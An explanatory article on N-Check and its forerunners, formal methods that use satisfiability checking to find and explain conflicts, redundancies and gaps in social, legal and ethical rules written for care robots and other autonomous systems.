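# N-Check: finding and explaining faults in social, legal and ethical rules for autonomous systems

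## Rules for robots and the first tools to check them, 2022 to 2023

An assistive-dressing robot helps a person with a physical impairment to put on clothes at home. In the design that researchers at the University of York have used as an example since 2022, the robot has moving arms, cameras and voice recognition. It takes readings from a smart watch that detects falls, and it can open and close the curtains through the home's automation system. If the user asks the robot to open the curtains while the user is still undressed, respect for the user's autonomy is a reason to obey, and protecting the user's privacy is a reason to refuse. A human carer would decide on the spot, but for a robot, somebody has to specify in advance when each consideration takes priority.

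Researchers in this field group social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural norms under the name SLEEC norms. A normative requirement is one that keeps a system's behaviour within these norms.

N-Check is a method for finding faults in a set of normative requirements and showing the people who wrote them which clauses cause the faults. *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* (Feng, Townsend and colleagues, 2024) introduced it at ICSE, a software engineering conference, and won an ACM SIGSOFT Distinguished Paper Award. The fourteen authors worked at the University of Toronto, the University of York, Smith College and the University of Brasília. Their software, LEGOS-SLEEC, turns questions about the rules into logical formulas and passes them to a solver called LEGOS. The method grew out of a procedure for deriving rules, a language for writing them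 and two checking tools, all developed earlier by overlapping groups of the same people.

### From principles to rules

Townsend, Paterson and colleagues set out the procedure in *From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous-Agent Rules* (2022). It has five stages and begins with a list of principles. The core of the list is the seven duties of the philosopher W. D. Ross: fidelity, reparation, gratitude, non-maleficence, benevolence, self-improvement and justice. Townsend and colleagues add autonomy, privacy and other principles from law, professional codes and AI ethics guidelines. They leave the list unranked because they think a principle's weight depends on where the robot will work.

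A principle like autonomy is too abstract for a robot to act on, so in the second stage the stakeholders (users, carers, lawyers, ethicists, engineers and others) pick a concrete proxy for it, such as giving an instruction or granting consent. Roboticists list what the robot can do, and the group works out how each ability relates to a proxy. This keeps the rules within the robot's abilities, since a rule about facial expressions is no use to a robot that cannot recognise them. Voice recognition, for example, relates to autonomy because the user gives orders through it. This leads to a preliminary rule that the robot should open the curtains when the user tells it to.

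In the third stage the group looks for concerns, meaning points where following the rule would damage some norm. Here the concern is privacy. In the fourth stage the stakeholders address the conflict this creates by judging which principle matters more in this setting and writing an exception, which Townsend and colleagues call a defeater. If the user is undressed, the robot leaves the curtains closed and explains why. In the fifth stage the stakeholders note how the amended rule affects each principle, then look for new concerns. The exception helps privacy but reduces autonomy, and a flat refusal might distress the user badly enough to count as psychological harm. So they add an exception to the exception, under which the robot opens the curtains if the user is highly distressed.

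One could dispute that outcome, since a highly distressed person is arguably the last person whose privacy a machine should give up. Townsend and colleagues hold that consulting stakeholders makes the result legitimate, but they do not claim to have found the right answer. They expect some moral conflicts to remain unresolved. They also hold that no list of exceptions is ever complete, so the group stops when further refinement adds nothing relevant. They call the work a proof of concept, and the dressing robot is its only extended example.

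The procedure also makes it easy to miss a clash between two finished rules. The group finishes one preliminary rule before moving on to the next and relies throughout on people to notice problems.

### A language for the rules

A machine can check rules only if they are written in a fixed form. In *Specification and Validation of Normative Rules for Autonomous Agents*, Getir Yaman, Burholt and colleagues (2023) presented SLEEC DSL, a domain-specific language (a small formal language built for one job) that they designed with ethicists, lawyers and people from health and social care. A specification starts by defining events and measures. An event is something that happens at an instant, such as `CurtainsOpened`. A measure is a value that the robot can read at any time, such as whether the user is undressed or how distressed the user is. The rules come next, each in the form "when trigger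 then response".

*Specification, validation and verification of social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural requirements* (Getir Yaman, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), the full journal account of the language, includes a version of the curtain rule. The rule begins with `when CurtainOpenRqt then CurtainsOpened within 60 seconds`. The request is the trigger, opening the curtains is the response, and "within" sets the deadline. A defeater, `unless userUnderDressed then RefuseRequest within 30 seconds`, replaces that response with another. A second defeater, `unless userDistressed > medium then CurtainsOpened within 60 seconds`, overrides everything before it, so the robot opens the curtains for a user who is both underdressed and highly distressed. A defeater can also have a condition but no response, in which case it lifts the obligation without replacing it.

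The remaining construct, "otherwise", specifies a fallback for a response that misses its deadline. One rule for the dressing robot allows 30 seconds for a health check; otherwise the robot must call support. A response can also be a ban. For example, the rule for a firefighting drone that has just sounded its alarm includes `then not GoHome within 5 minutes`. In the journal version, every ban needs a time limit, because without one the rule would block the event permanently.

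Getir Yaman and colleagues tested the language with five experts with backgrounds in ethics, law, psychology and engineering, who wrote 13 rules for the drone and 14 for the dressing robot. The experts found the language intuitive, though they reworded some rules because of its restrictions, mainly on negation. The trial was small, but it shows that experts in ethics and law can write rules that a machine can process.

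### Why a set of rules is hard to check by eye

A single rule in this language is easy to read, but thirty together are not, partly because of the exceptions. In ordinary logic, learning a new fact never removes a conclusion already drawn, but with defeaters it can. For example, learning that the user is undressed cancels the conclusion that the curtains should open. Logicians call such reasoning non-monotonic, and readers have to work through it case by case. The curtain rule has three cases, so combining it with another three-case rule gives nine combinations to consider.

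Deadlines also make rules harder to check. If one rule requires an event and another forbids it, they conflict only when the ban covers all the time left to meet the requirement, which depends on when each rule was triggered.

The lawyers, psychologists and engineers who write the rules have different priorities and may never compare their rules clause by clause. Feng and colleagues give the example of a privacy rule that conflicts with a rule for claustrophobic patients, who may insist on open curtains while the robot dresses them. They also point to duplication, as when a social rule about respecting privacy covers the same ground as a legal rule about data protection. They add that even a single author can produce such faults, because the norms themselves conflict.

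One standard way to have a computer look for contradictions is to ask about satisfiability. A formula is satisfiable if at least one assignment of values to its variables makes it true. Take three statements that can each be true or false: someone has requested open curtains, the user is undressed, the curtains are open. Reading the arrow as "if, then", compare these two lines:

```
(requested → open) and (undressed → not open)
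(requested → open) and (undressed → not open) and requested and undressed
```

The upper line is satisfiable (SAT), for example when a dressed user makes a request and the curtains are open. The lower line is unsatisfiable (UNSAT) because the request requires the curtains to be open while the user being undressed requires them to be closed, so none of the eight possible assignments satisfies it. The two rules on their own are satisfiable, since both hold when nobody makes a request. To find the conflict, a checker has to include in the formula the situation in which both rules apply.

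### SLEECVAL

Getir Yaman and colleagues released SLEECVAL, the first tool for SLEEC DSL, together with the language in 2023. It translates each rule into tock-CSP rather than using satisfiability. CSP (communicating sequential processes) is an algebra for describing the sequences of events a system can go through, and tock-CSP adds an event called "tock" that marks the passing of one unit of time. The model checker FDR then searches the possible sequences. To test whether two rules conflict, SLEECVAL runs their processes together and uses FDR to look for a deadlock, a point at which nothing further can happen, not even a tock.

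In the paper's example, one rule requires the curtains to open within three seconds of a request, and another forbids opening them if the user is undressed. If an undressed user makes a request and three seconds pass, time cannot advance, because the deadline has arrived, and the curtains cannot open, because the other rule forbids it. The redundancy check tests whether one of two rules already guarantees the other. For example, a rule that dressing must finish adds nothing to a rule that it must finish within two minutes.

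In trials, SLEECVAL found four conflicting pairs and two redundant pairs among nine rules for the dressing robot. It found one conflict and seven redundancies among seven rules for a firefighting drone. The checks took under 30 seconds for the robot and under 70 seconds for the drone. Getir Yaman and colleagues expected checking 100 to 200 rules to take no more than tens of minutes. That looks optimistic, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of rules. Scaling up the dressing-robot time gives about an hour for 100 rules and about four hours for 200. The actual times would be lower if rules in large sets share fewer events and measures, because SLEECVAL skips pairs that have none in common.

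The drone's only conflict depends on the meaning of "unless". One rule requires an alarm when the battery is critical and a person is near. The other makes an exception in the same circumstances, replacing the alarm with a flight home. Getir Yaman and colleagues take the exception to prohibit the alarm. If the exception only removed the duty to sound the alarm, the drone could sound it and fly home, and the rules would be compatible.

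In the journal account, Getir Yaman and colleagues explain that they chose the process algebra tock-CSP because it let them check the rules against each other and also check a robot's design against the rules by model checking. First-order logic would have served only for the first task. They tested a model of the drone's control software and found a run in which the drone sounds its alarm and heads home one time unit later, breaking the five-minute ban. Troquard and colleagues, a separate group, used classical logic instead in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* (2023). They argued from the linguistic form of SLEEC rules that classical logic can express them, and used the translation to check consistency and to work out a robot's obligations from what it observes.

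The weak point of SLEECVAL was its output. Kleijwegt, Getir Yaman and Calinescu (2025), in *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs*, give an example with two rules about a user who has fallen. The first is `when DetectUserFallen then CallEmergencySupport within 2 minutes unless emergencyLevel>L4 then CallEmergencySupport`. Against it stands `when DetectUserFallen and emergencyLevel<L2 then not CallEmergencySupport within 2 minutes`. SLEECVAL reports the conflict like this:

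```
<DetectUserFallen, emergencyLevel.E1, emergencyLevel.E1, tock, ..., tock>
```

A reader who knows CSP can decode the trace. The user falls, the robot assesses the emergency level as low, and the two minutes pass, at which point one rule requires a call that the other forbids. But the trace contains neither the rules' names nor the forbidden call. The levels start with L in the rules and E in the trace, so the reader also has to guess that E1 is below L2. A lawyer would learn little from this. Kleijwegt and colleagues' paper presents a tool that uses a language model to explain such traces.

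### AutoCheck and the remaining gaps

Later in 2023, Feng, Marsso and colleagues proposed FormaTive, a framework with a checker built on satisfiability, in *Towards a Formal Framework for Normative Requirements Elicitation*, presented at the software engineering conference ASE. The checker is called AutoCheck in the 2024 paper on N-Check. According to that paper, it highlights the causes of conflicts and redundancies, which helps stakeholders while they are still drawing up their rules.

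Feng and colleagues justified N-Check by what these two tools lacked. They wrote that SLEECVAL handles only interactions between two rules, and the SLEECVAL paper confirms that the tool "examines each pair of rules". *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (2026), a survey, still describes the method in terms of pairs. The limit matters because three rules can clash when no two of them do. Suppose the robot must call support within five minutes of a fall, must open the curtains within five minutes of calling support, and must keep the curtains closed for ten minutes after a fall. The robot can obey any two of these rules but not all three once the user falls, and a pairwise check will not find the problem.

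The complaint that SLEECVAL's output takes expertise to read is also justified. In a preliminary study by Getir Yaman and colleagues, eight users, including lawyers and philosophers, found the tool easy to use but asked for more meaningful messages about conflicts and redundancies.

The claims about AutoCheck are harder to confirm. Feng and colleagues list three faults that N-Check can detect and AutoCheck cannot: situational conflicts, where a rule becomes impossible to obey only in some circumstances; over-restrictiveness, where the rules prevent the system from doing its job; and insufficiency, where a system can obey every rule and still cause a harm the stakeholders wanted to prevent. But the abstract of the 2023 paper lists "concerns", along with conflicts and redundancies, among the things its analysis identifies. In the 2024 paper, a concern is a harm that an insufficient set of rules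 lets through. AutoCheck may therefore have had some check for insufficiency in 2023, though nothing in that abstract suggests a check for situational conflicts or over-restrictiveness.

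## How N-Check finds faults in a rule set, January 2024

N-Check defines each kind of fault by the histories that a rule set allows. Feng and colleagues represent a history as a trace, a finite list of moments in time order. Each moment has a time, the events that happen then and a value for every measure. This trace has two moments:

```
minute 1   OpenCurtainRequest   underDressed = false
minute 3   OpenCurtain          underDressed = false
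```

A trace obeys a rule if the required response follows every time the trigger occurs, so a trace in which the trigger never occurs also obeys it. The duty `OpenCurtain within 30 minutes` requires at least one opening between the trigger and the end of the thirtieth minute, inclusive. The ban `not OpenCurtain within 30 minutes` forbids any opening in that period. A response with no time limit is due at the same moment as its trigger, and the time limit for an "otherwise" fallback starts when the first deadline passes. L(Rules) is the set of all traces that obey every rule in the rule set.

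Before checking anything, N-Check removes the defeaters by a step called normalisation, which rewrites each "unless" as a plain condition. The paper's main example, rule r5, changes like this:

```
before   when OpenCurtainRequest then OpenCurtain within 30 minutes unless underDressed
after    when OpenCurtainRequest and not underDressed then OpenCurtain within 30 minutes
```

A defeater with its own response produces an extra rule. The longer curtain rule in the journal account of SLEEC DSL has two defeaters, so it becomes three rules: one for highly distressed users, one for undressed users who are not highly distressed, and one for everybody else. No two of these conditions can be true at once, so the order of the clauses no longer matters.

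Under this reading, "unless" removes a duty but does not forbid anything. The two drone rules that SLEECVAL reported as a conflict would therefore be compatible. The condition in r5 also applies only at the moment of the request. If a dressed user asks the robot to open the curtains and undresses two minutes later, r5 still requires the robot to open them. Stakeholders who want a different outcome have to add a rule for the moment of undressing, and that rule may conflict with r5.

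### Redundancy, vacuous conflict, over-restrictiveness and insufficiency

A rule is redundant if removing it would allow no new traces. Suppose r6 requires the robot to signal at once when a dressed user asks for open curtains, and r7 requires it to open them within 20 minutes of signalling. The curtains then always open within 20 minutes of such a request, so r5, which allows 30 minutes, is redundant. If r7 allowed 40 minutes, the robot could open the curtains after 35 without breaking r6 or r7, and r5 would no longer be redundant. Redundancy is defined for one rule at a time, so two identical rules are both redundant even though deleting both would change what the set allows. It is therefore safer to repeat the check after each deletion.

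A rule is in vacuous conflict if no trace in L(Rules) triggers it. Rule r5 requires the curtains to be opened within 30 minutes of a request from a dressed user, but r8 forbids opening them for 40 minutes after any request. No trace that triggers r5 can satisfy both rules, so r5 is in vacuous conflict. Rule r8 is not, because the two rules still allow requests from undressed users, which trigger only r8.

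The other two faults depend on what the system is for and what its designers fear, so Feng and colleagues added a way to state both. A fact, in their sense, has the form "exists event while response". Unlike a rule, which applies only if its trigger occurs, a fact requires the event to occur at least once.

Rules are over-restrictive for a stated purpose if no trace obeys them all and also achieves the purpose. In the paper's example, r9 requires the robot to call support within 10 minutes of a fall, and r10 requires it to leave the user within 15 minutes of calling. The robot must therefore be gone by minute 25 at the latest. The stated purpose is to stay with the user for at least 30 minutes:

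```
exists UserFallen while not LeaveUser within 30 minutes
```

No trace can satisfy this fact and both rules. But the test is lenient because one suitable trace is enough to pass it. If r9 allowed 20 minutes for the call, the robot could call at minute 20 and leave at minute 35. The rules would pass even though they would also let the robot call support and leave as soon as the user fell.

Rules are insufficient if some trace obeys them all while a stated concern still occurs. The example here adapts the paper's own, whose privacy concern, as printed, describes a user who is dressed. Let the concern be that the robot opens the curtains after a request from an undressed user:

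```
exists OpenCurtainRequest and underDressed while OpenCurtain within 30 minutes
```

If r5 is the only rule, an undressed user can make a request at minute 1 and the robot can open the curtains at minute 3. This trace satisfies r5, because "unless underDressed" only removes the duty to open them. Preventing the harm requires a separate ban, such as `when OpenCurtainRequest and underDressed then not OpenCurtain within 30 minutes`. Even with this ban, the robot could open the curtains at minute 32 while the user is still undressed, and the check would not report it because the concern covers only 30 minutes.

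### Turning four checks into one question

Each of these four checks comes down to whether L(Rules) and a set of facts have a trace in common. For over-restrictiveness and insufficiency, the stakeholders supply the fact. For the other two, N-Check builds it from the rule under examination, r. The fact TRIG(r) states that r's trigger occurs at least once, with its condition true. The fact NONCOMP(r) states that the trigger occurs and the required response does not follow. For r5, the second of these is:

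```
exists OpenCurtainRequest and not underDressed while not (OpenCurtain within 30 minutes)
```

Writing T for the translation into logic, N-Check passes these formulas to the solver:

```
vacuous conflict     T(Rules) ∧ T(TRIG(r)) ∧ axiom
redundancy           T(Rules without r) ∧ T(NONCOMP(r)) ∧ axiom
over-restrictiveness T(Rules) ∧ T(purpose) ∧ axiom
insufficiency        T(Rules) ∧ T(concern) ∧ axiom
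```

A trace satisfies the redundancy formula if it breaks r and obeys all the other rules. If no such trace exists, the other rules already guarantee r. For r5, the formula has no solution because r6 and r7 require an opening by minute 20 and NONCOMP(r5) excludes one before minute 31.

An UNSAT answer is bad news in three of the checks and good news in the fourth:

| Check | UNSAT means | SAT means |
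|---|---|---|
| Vacuous conflict | Triggering r always breaks some rule | Some trace triggers r and obeys every rule |
| Redundancy | r adds nothing | Some trace breaks r and obeys every other rule |
| Over-restrictiveness | The rules make the purpose impossible | At least one lawful trace achieves the purpose |
| Insufficiency | The rules prevent the concern | The concern can occur with every rule obeyed |

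Each formula contains the whole rule set (except r itself in the redundancy check), so N-Check can find clashes among three or more rules. For example, with the three clashing rules described earlier (about a fall, the call for support and the curtains), adding TRIG for the first rule makes the formula unsatisfiable.

The logic itself is FOL\*, a version of first-order logic in which "for every" and "there exists" range over relational objects, meaning records with named attributes. Each occurrence of an event is an object with a time, and so is each reading of the measures. A further attribute marks whether the object exists in the solution. The general translation gives this formula for r5:

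```
∀ q : OpenCurtainRequest · ∃ m : Measures ·
    m.time = q.time ∧ ( ¬m.underDressed ⇒
        ∃ c : OpenCurtain · q.time ≤ c.time ≤ q.time + 30 )
```

Every request q comes with a reading m taken at the same time, and if m records that the user is not underdressed, an opening c follows within 30 minutes.

The axiom in the earlier formulas states that two readings taken at the same time have the same value for every measure. Without it, in the check on r5 and r8, TRIG(r5) could use a reading in which the user is dressed while r5 used another from the same minute in which the user is undressed. The duty to open the curtains would then not apply, and the solver would find a solution where there should be none.

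Feng and colleagues prove that the formula has a solution if and only if some trace obeys the rules and satisfies the facts. The four checks therefore find every fault of the kinds they look for and report no false ones. This holds for the rules as written, with "unless" read as described above.

### The solver and when it stops

A trace can contain any number of events, so a solver cannot try every possible trace. *Early Verification of Legal Compliance via Bounded Satisfiability Checking* (Feng, Marsso and colleagues, 2022) presented LEGOS, a tool for checking software requirements against laws such as Ontario's health privacy act. LEGOS starts with an empty set of objects and adds to it only when necessary.

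In each round, LEGOS replaces "for every object" with a list of the objects in the set, and lets each "there exists" introduce a new object. It passes the result to Z3, a general-purpose solver that handles arithmetic. This version of the problem is looser than the original because the new objects do not yet have to obey the "for every" conditions. If the looser version has no solution, neither does the original, however many events a trace contains, and LEGOS returns UNSAT. Otherwise, LEGOS checks whether the objects already in the set are enough for a solution. If not, it adds objects from the looser solution and starts another round. It also adds requirements only as needed, starting with none and adding one whenever a candidate solution breaks it.

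In the check on r5 and r8, for example, TRIG(r5) adds a request from a dressed user, r5 adds an opening within 30 minutes, and r8 excludes that opening. No further events can resolve this conflict, so the answer is UNSAT.

Satisfiability is undecidable for the temporal logic that LEGOS accepts as input, so no program can settle every case. In the LEGOS paper, Feng and colleagues prove that any answer the solver returns is correct, and that it always stops if the search has a finite limit on the number of objects in a solution. With a limit, LEGOS can return a third answer, "bounded-UNSAT", meaning that no solution exists within the limit but a larger one might. Without a limit, it searches until it finds a solution or proves that there is none, and may run forever.

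A small set of SLEEC rules can cause an endless search. Suppose a warning lamp must go off within ten minutes of coming on, must come on within ten minutes of going off, and must never do both at the same moment. Each object that LEGOS adds then requires another, later one. The looser version always has a solution but the original never does, so the search continues until it reaches a limit. Under the definitions, traces are finite. Because this lamp has to blink forever, the rules count as a vacuous conflict, even though a real lamp could obey them for as long as it had power.

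Feng and colleagues checked 18 legal properties of four systems, testing each property under four settings, one of which had no limits. The 72 trials gave 31 solutions, 36 UNSAT answers and five bounded-UNSAT answers, and the slowest took 32 minutes. Every search without limits finished with a definite answer.

A solution is finite, so it is easy to verify by putting its values back into the formula. An UNSAT answer is harder to verify because it has to hold for every possible number of objects. In *Diagnosis via Proofs of Unsatisfiability for First-Order Logic with Relational Objects*, Feng, Marsso and Chechik (2024) therefore made the solver record a proof that a separate procedure can check.

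### Situational conflicts

Two rules can be compatible most of the time but conflict in particular circumstances. *LEGOS-SLEEC* (Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a care robot. One rule requires a call to emergency services within 300 seconds of a smoke alarm. Another blocks the call if a person is on the floor and has not agreed to it. If both situations occur at once, the robot cannot obey both rules.

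In the 2024 paper's example, whether two rules conflict depends on timing. Rule r11 requires the robot to open the curtains within 40 minutes of calling support. Rule r5′, an artificial variant of r5, forbids opening them for 30 minutes after a dressed user's request. If the robot calls support at minute 1, it must open the curtains by minute 41. If a dressed user then makes a request at minute 11, while the curtains are still closed, the ban lasts until minute 41 and the robot cannot obey both rules. Had the request come at minute 6, the ban would have ended at minute 36, leaving the robot five minutes to open them.

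Feng and colleagues define this fault in terms of situations. A situation is a history that ends when an event triggers the rule, with no rule broken so far. It may also fix some later values of measures, since those can be outside the robot's control. The rule is in situational conflict if there is a situation in which every possible continuation breaks at least one rule. A vacuous conflict is the extreme case in which this is true of every situation.

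A situational conflict means that a robot can reach such a trap without having broken a rule, though it may be able to avoid the trap. In the curtain example, a robot that opened the curtains at minute 5 would never reach it.

The definition requires a situation whose continuations all fail. N-Check cannot pass the condition "all continuations fail" directly to a satisfiability solver, which searches for one thing that meets a set of conditions. Feng and colleagues replace that condition with a test that looks only at the obligations in force when the situation ends.

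An obligation is active from its trigger until the robot fulfils or violates it. It is forced if the rule offers no alternative that the robot could still carry out, such as an "otherwise" fallback. It is blocked if a forced obligation of the opposite kind makes it impossible to fulfil. A forced ban blocks a duty if the ban lasts at least until the duty's deadline, and a forced duty blocks a ban if the duty is due by the time the ban ends. Every active ban has already started, so the solver can compare end times instead of examining the continuations.

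If the request comes at minute 11, the duty to open the curtains and the ban on opening them both end at minute 41. Neither has a fallback, so both are forced and each blocks the other. If the request comes at minute 6, the ban ends before the duty does and blocks nothing. A fallback would also remove the conflict. If r11 ended with `otherwise NurseCalled within 5 minutes`, the robot could let the deadline pass and call a nurse by minute 46.

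These definitions are circular, since whether an obligation is forced can depend on whether its fallback is blocked, which in turn depends on whether the fallback's opponent is forced. Writing out all the dependencies in advance could make the formula grow exponentially with the number of obligations, so N-Check has LEGOS expand each definition only when the search needs it.

The resulting formula describes a history that breaks no rule, ends with r's trigger and leaves r's response blocked. If the formula is satisfiable, r has a situational conflict, and the solution is an example of the situation in which it occurs. Feng and colleagues prove that every conflict found this way is real.

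The converse does not hold, because some conflicts depend on obligations that arise later. Feng and colleagues call these transitive conflicts and illustrate them with four abstract rules. Here are the same rules with curtain and dressing events filled in:

```
when OpenCurtainRequest then OpenCurtain within 5 minutes
when DressingStarted    then not OpenCurtain within 4 minutes
when DressingRequest    then DressingStarted within 3 minutes
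when OpenCurtainRequest then not DressingStarted within 1 minute
```

In this version, the robot starts dressing the user at minute 9. At minute 10 the user asks it to open the curtains and to start dressing again. The curtains must open by minute 15. The current ban on opening them ends at minute 13, so it leaves minutes 14 and 15 free and does not block the duty. But the robot must restart dressing by minute 13, and the last rule excludes minutes 10 and 11. Restarting at minute 12 bans opening the curtains until minute 16, and restarting at minute 13 bans it until minute 17. Either way, the robot cannot open them by minute 15, so from minute 10 it cannot avoid breaking a rule.

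Detecting this at minute 10 would require checking every time at which dressing might restart, which would bring back the "for all" that the method was designed to avoid. Feng and colleagues leave the problem to future work. LEGOS-SLEEC produces a proof of correctness when it finds no faults, but that proof cannot rule out transitive conflicts.

N-Check can still find part of the problem in this example. If dressing restarts at minute 12, the new ban outlasts the duty to open the curtains, so N-Check can then report a situational conflict for the second rule. The stakeholders would learn that the curtain and dressing rules can clash, but not that the clash was unavoidable from the moment the user made the two requests.

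## How faults are explained, and the trial on nine systems, 2024

A bare answer of SAT or UNSAT would help a lawyer no more than SLEECVAL's traces did, so N-Check translates the solver's result back into the language of the rules. If the result is UNSAT, N-Check follows the solver's proof back to the clauses that caused the fault. It prints the solution to a SAT result as a trace.

### Clauses from a proof

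Feng and colleagues illustrate the use of proofs with two abstract rules:

```
r13   when A then B within 10 minutes
r14   when A and P(A) then B within 20 minutes
```

Rule r14 is redundant, because whenever it applies, r13 already requires B sooner. To establish this, N-Check asks LEGOS for a trace that obeys r13 and breaks r14. No such trace exists, and LEGOS records its reasoning as a list of steps, each with the earlier steps it depends on. Condensed and put into words, the proof runs:

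```
1   every A has a B within 10 minutes              r13
2   some A has P true and no B within 20 minutes   NONCOMP(r14)
3   call that A a1                                 from 2
4   a1 has a B within 10 minutes; call it b1       from 1, 3
5   b1 is not within 20 minutes of a1              from 3, 4
6   contradiction                                  from 4, 5
```

Once the proof has replaced "every" and "some" with particular events, it needs only two contradictory statements about the times of a1 and b1. During translation, N-Check records which piece of logic each trigger, condition, response and deadline became, so it can trace the contradiction back to the wording of the rules. Here it highlights A and "B within 10 minutes" in r13, and A and "B within 20 minutes" in r14. It leaves P(A) unmarked because the contradiction does not depend on it. A stakeholder can conclude that r14 would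 still be redundant if its condition were rewritten, but that shortening its deadline to five minutes would remove the redundancy.

N-Check explains redundancy, vacuous conflict and over-restrictiveness in this way. For the curtain rules, it reports that r5 is redundant because of r6 and r7, and highlights the clauses responsible.

A solver's proof also contains many unnecessary steps. In their paper on proofs, presented at the ASE conference in October 2024, Feng and colleagues define a format for FOL\* proofs and a procedure that checks and trims them together. The procedure works backwards from the final contradiction, checking the steps that the contradiction depends on and skipping the rest. It rejects the proof if any step fails the check. It still relies on an outside solver for purely arithmetic steps, so users must trust that solver for those steps.

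They tested this on eight rule sets. Six came from systems in the N-Check trial described below. The other two were for Tabiat, a smartphone app that tracks symptoms of chronic lung disease, and Casper, a robot that helps people with dementia. Across 52 UNSAT results, recording the proof added an average of 0.03 seconds. Checking it took less than 0.3 seconds in every case but one, which took about two seconds. Trimming shrank the proof files by 54% to 94%. For one conflict in Tabiat, it cut the proof from 963 steps to 93.

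A proof gives one reason for a fault, but there may be others. If two separate groups of rules each make r5 redundant, the highlighted clauses will come from whichever group the solver used. Stakeholders who repair the highlighted clauses therefore need to run the check again. Trimming also does not guarantee the shortest explanation.

### Traces, and conflicts that need both

For insufficiency, N-Check prints the trace that the solver found, in which the system obeys every rule and the harm still happens. It cannot highlight the faulty clause, because the fault is usually something the rules leave out. The stakeholders have to work out for themselves which rule would have prevented the harm.

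For a situational conflict, N-Check works in two passes. The first finds a situation in which a rule's response is blocked. N-Check then adds that situation to the rules as a set of facts and asks whether any trace satisfies everything. The answer is UNSAT, which confirms the conflict, and the proof identifies the clauses responsible. Feng and colleagues give an example about a patient who has fallen, shown here in a shortened layout:

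```
time 0    PatientFallen, CallSupport
          underDressed = false, patientNotDeaf = false
blocked   ProvideCompanionship
rule      when PatientFallen then ProvideCompanionship unless patientNotDeaf
because   when CallSupport then not ProvideCompanionship
```

The patient is deaf, so the exception does not apply and the robot must keep the patient company at once. The robot is also calling support at that moment, and the other rule forbids companionship during the call. Neither response has a time limit, so the robot cannot do one first and the other later. Giving the first rule a deadline of a few minutes would remove this conflict. The value of `underDressed` does not affect the conflict, but the trace lists every measure.

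### Nine systems and 233 rules

To test N-Check, Feng and colleagues split into two groups. One developed the method. The other, the stakeholders, consisted of three engineers, a safety analyst and one specialist each in ethics, law, philosophy and psychology. The technical stakeholders chose nine real systems: one in use, five prototypes and three designs.

For each system, a team of two to five stakeholders wrote a set of rules, then met to review and agree on them by hand. The developers then ran LEGOS-SLEEC and held one session with each team. The team decided whether each reported fault was real or spurious, said which parts of the explanation had helped, and tried to repair the real faults. Building and evaluating the nine rule sets took about 140 hours.

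One of the systems, DAISY, guides patients through triage in a hospital emergency department. It can examine patients, collect data, give instructions and ask a clinician to step in. Feng, Marsso and colleagues give some of its rules in *Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models* (2024). One is `when MeetingUser then ExaminingPatient within 30 minutes unless patientStressed`. Another concerns patients of a particular religion: `when MeetingUser and patientXReligion then not ExaminingPatient`, with exceptions if the user directs otherwise or there is a medical emergency.

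These two rules are compatible under N-Check's definitions, though they appear to conflict. A ban with no time limit applies only at the moment it is triggered, so DAISY could obey both rules by examining the patient a minute later. If the stakeholders meant a lasting ban, the conflict checks would not reveal the mistake. The insufficiency check would reveal it if someone had stated the later examination as a concern.

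SafeSCAD monitors whether a driver who shares control with an autonomous vehicle is paying attention. AutoCar makes autonomous vehicles give priority to emergency vehicles. Its 19 rules contain 20 defeaters, whereas SafeSCAD's 28 rules contain three. The DPA system, which is not a robot, checks data processing agreements against the EU's data protection regulation.

The table gives the faults that the teams accepted as real, followed by the reports they rejected as spurious.

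| System | Purpose | Rules | Situational conflicts | Redundancies | Over-restrictive | Insufficient | Spurious |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALMI | Help for elderly and disabled people | 39 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| ASPEN | Forest protection | 15 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| AutoCar | Emergency-vehicle priority | 19 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| BSN | Health monitoring | 29 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| CSI-Cobot | Factory robot safety | 20 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 6 | 1 |
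| DAISY | Hospital triage | 26 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| DPA | Data agreements | 26 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| DressAssist | Dressing and basic care | 31 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| SafeSCAD | Driver attention | 28 | 8 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | | 233 | 20 | 8 | 2 | 38 | 6 |

The analysis took less than 50 seconds per system on a laptop. It found no vacuous conflicts, which Feng and colleagues attribute to the review by hand. AutoCheck, their earlier tool, found none either. In the later work on proofs, the method did find vacuous conflicts in Tabiat's rules and traced them to four of its 28 rules.

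The situational conflicts are the strongest reason to check the rules automatically. Each involved two or three rules and arose only when two or three of the 20 to 33 measures had particular values. Someone reading the rules one at a time would have little reason to think of that combination.

Insufficiency was the most common fault and the only one found in every system. It was also the hardest to judge. One team had to discuss whether letting patients disconnect the sensors that track their health was a harm. All six spurious reports were of insufficiency, and Feng and colleagues attribute them to concerns that the stakeholders had worded too broadly. The teams accepted every conflict, redundancy and case of over-restrictiveness as real, and confirmed that none of the redundancies was deliberate.

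### What the teams changed

Of the 87 changes the teams made to their rules, 60% added a rule, 23% refined one, 10% deleted one and 7% merged rules. The high share of additions makes sense, since most of the faults were insufficiencies. But AutoCar's team added 20 of the 52 new rules and deleted one, doubling its set from 19 rules to 38. Without AutoCar, additions make up about half of the changes.

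The teams also added 15 events or measures. Each one stands for something the system must be able to do or detect, so a rule that depends on a new measure may require a new sensor.

The teams repaired redundancies easily once they could see the duplicated clauses. For situational conflicts, they could see from the blocked response which two duties they had to rank. SafeSCAD's team repaired both cases of over-restrictiveness by refining and merging rules, but it left one other fault unrepaired as too complex. Feng and colleagues do not describe that fault, so it is hard to tell whether the explanation failed or the norms were difficult to reconcile.

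The order of repairs matters because one fault can hide another. In an example from Feng and colleagues, one rule requires B whenever A happens, and another forbids B for ten minutes after A. No lawful trace contains A, so N-Check cannot find any harm that begins with A, and every other rule triggered by A looks redundant. Feng and colleagues therefore recommend repairing vacuous conflicts first, then situational conflicts, then insufficiency and over-restrictiveness, and redundancies last.

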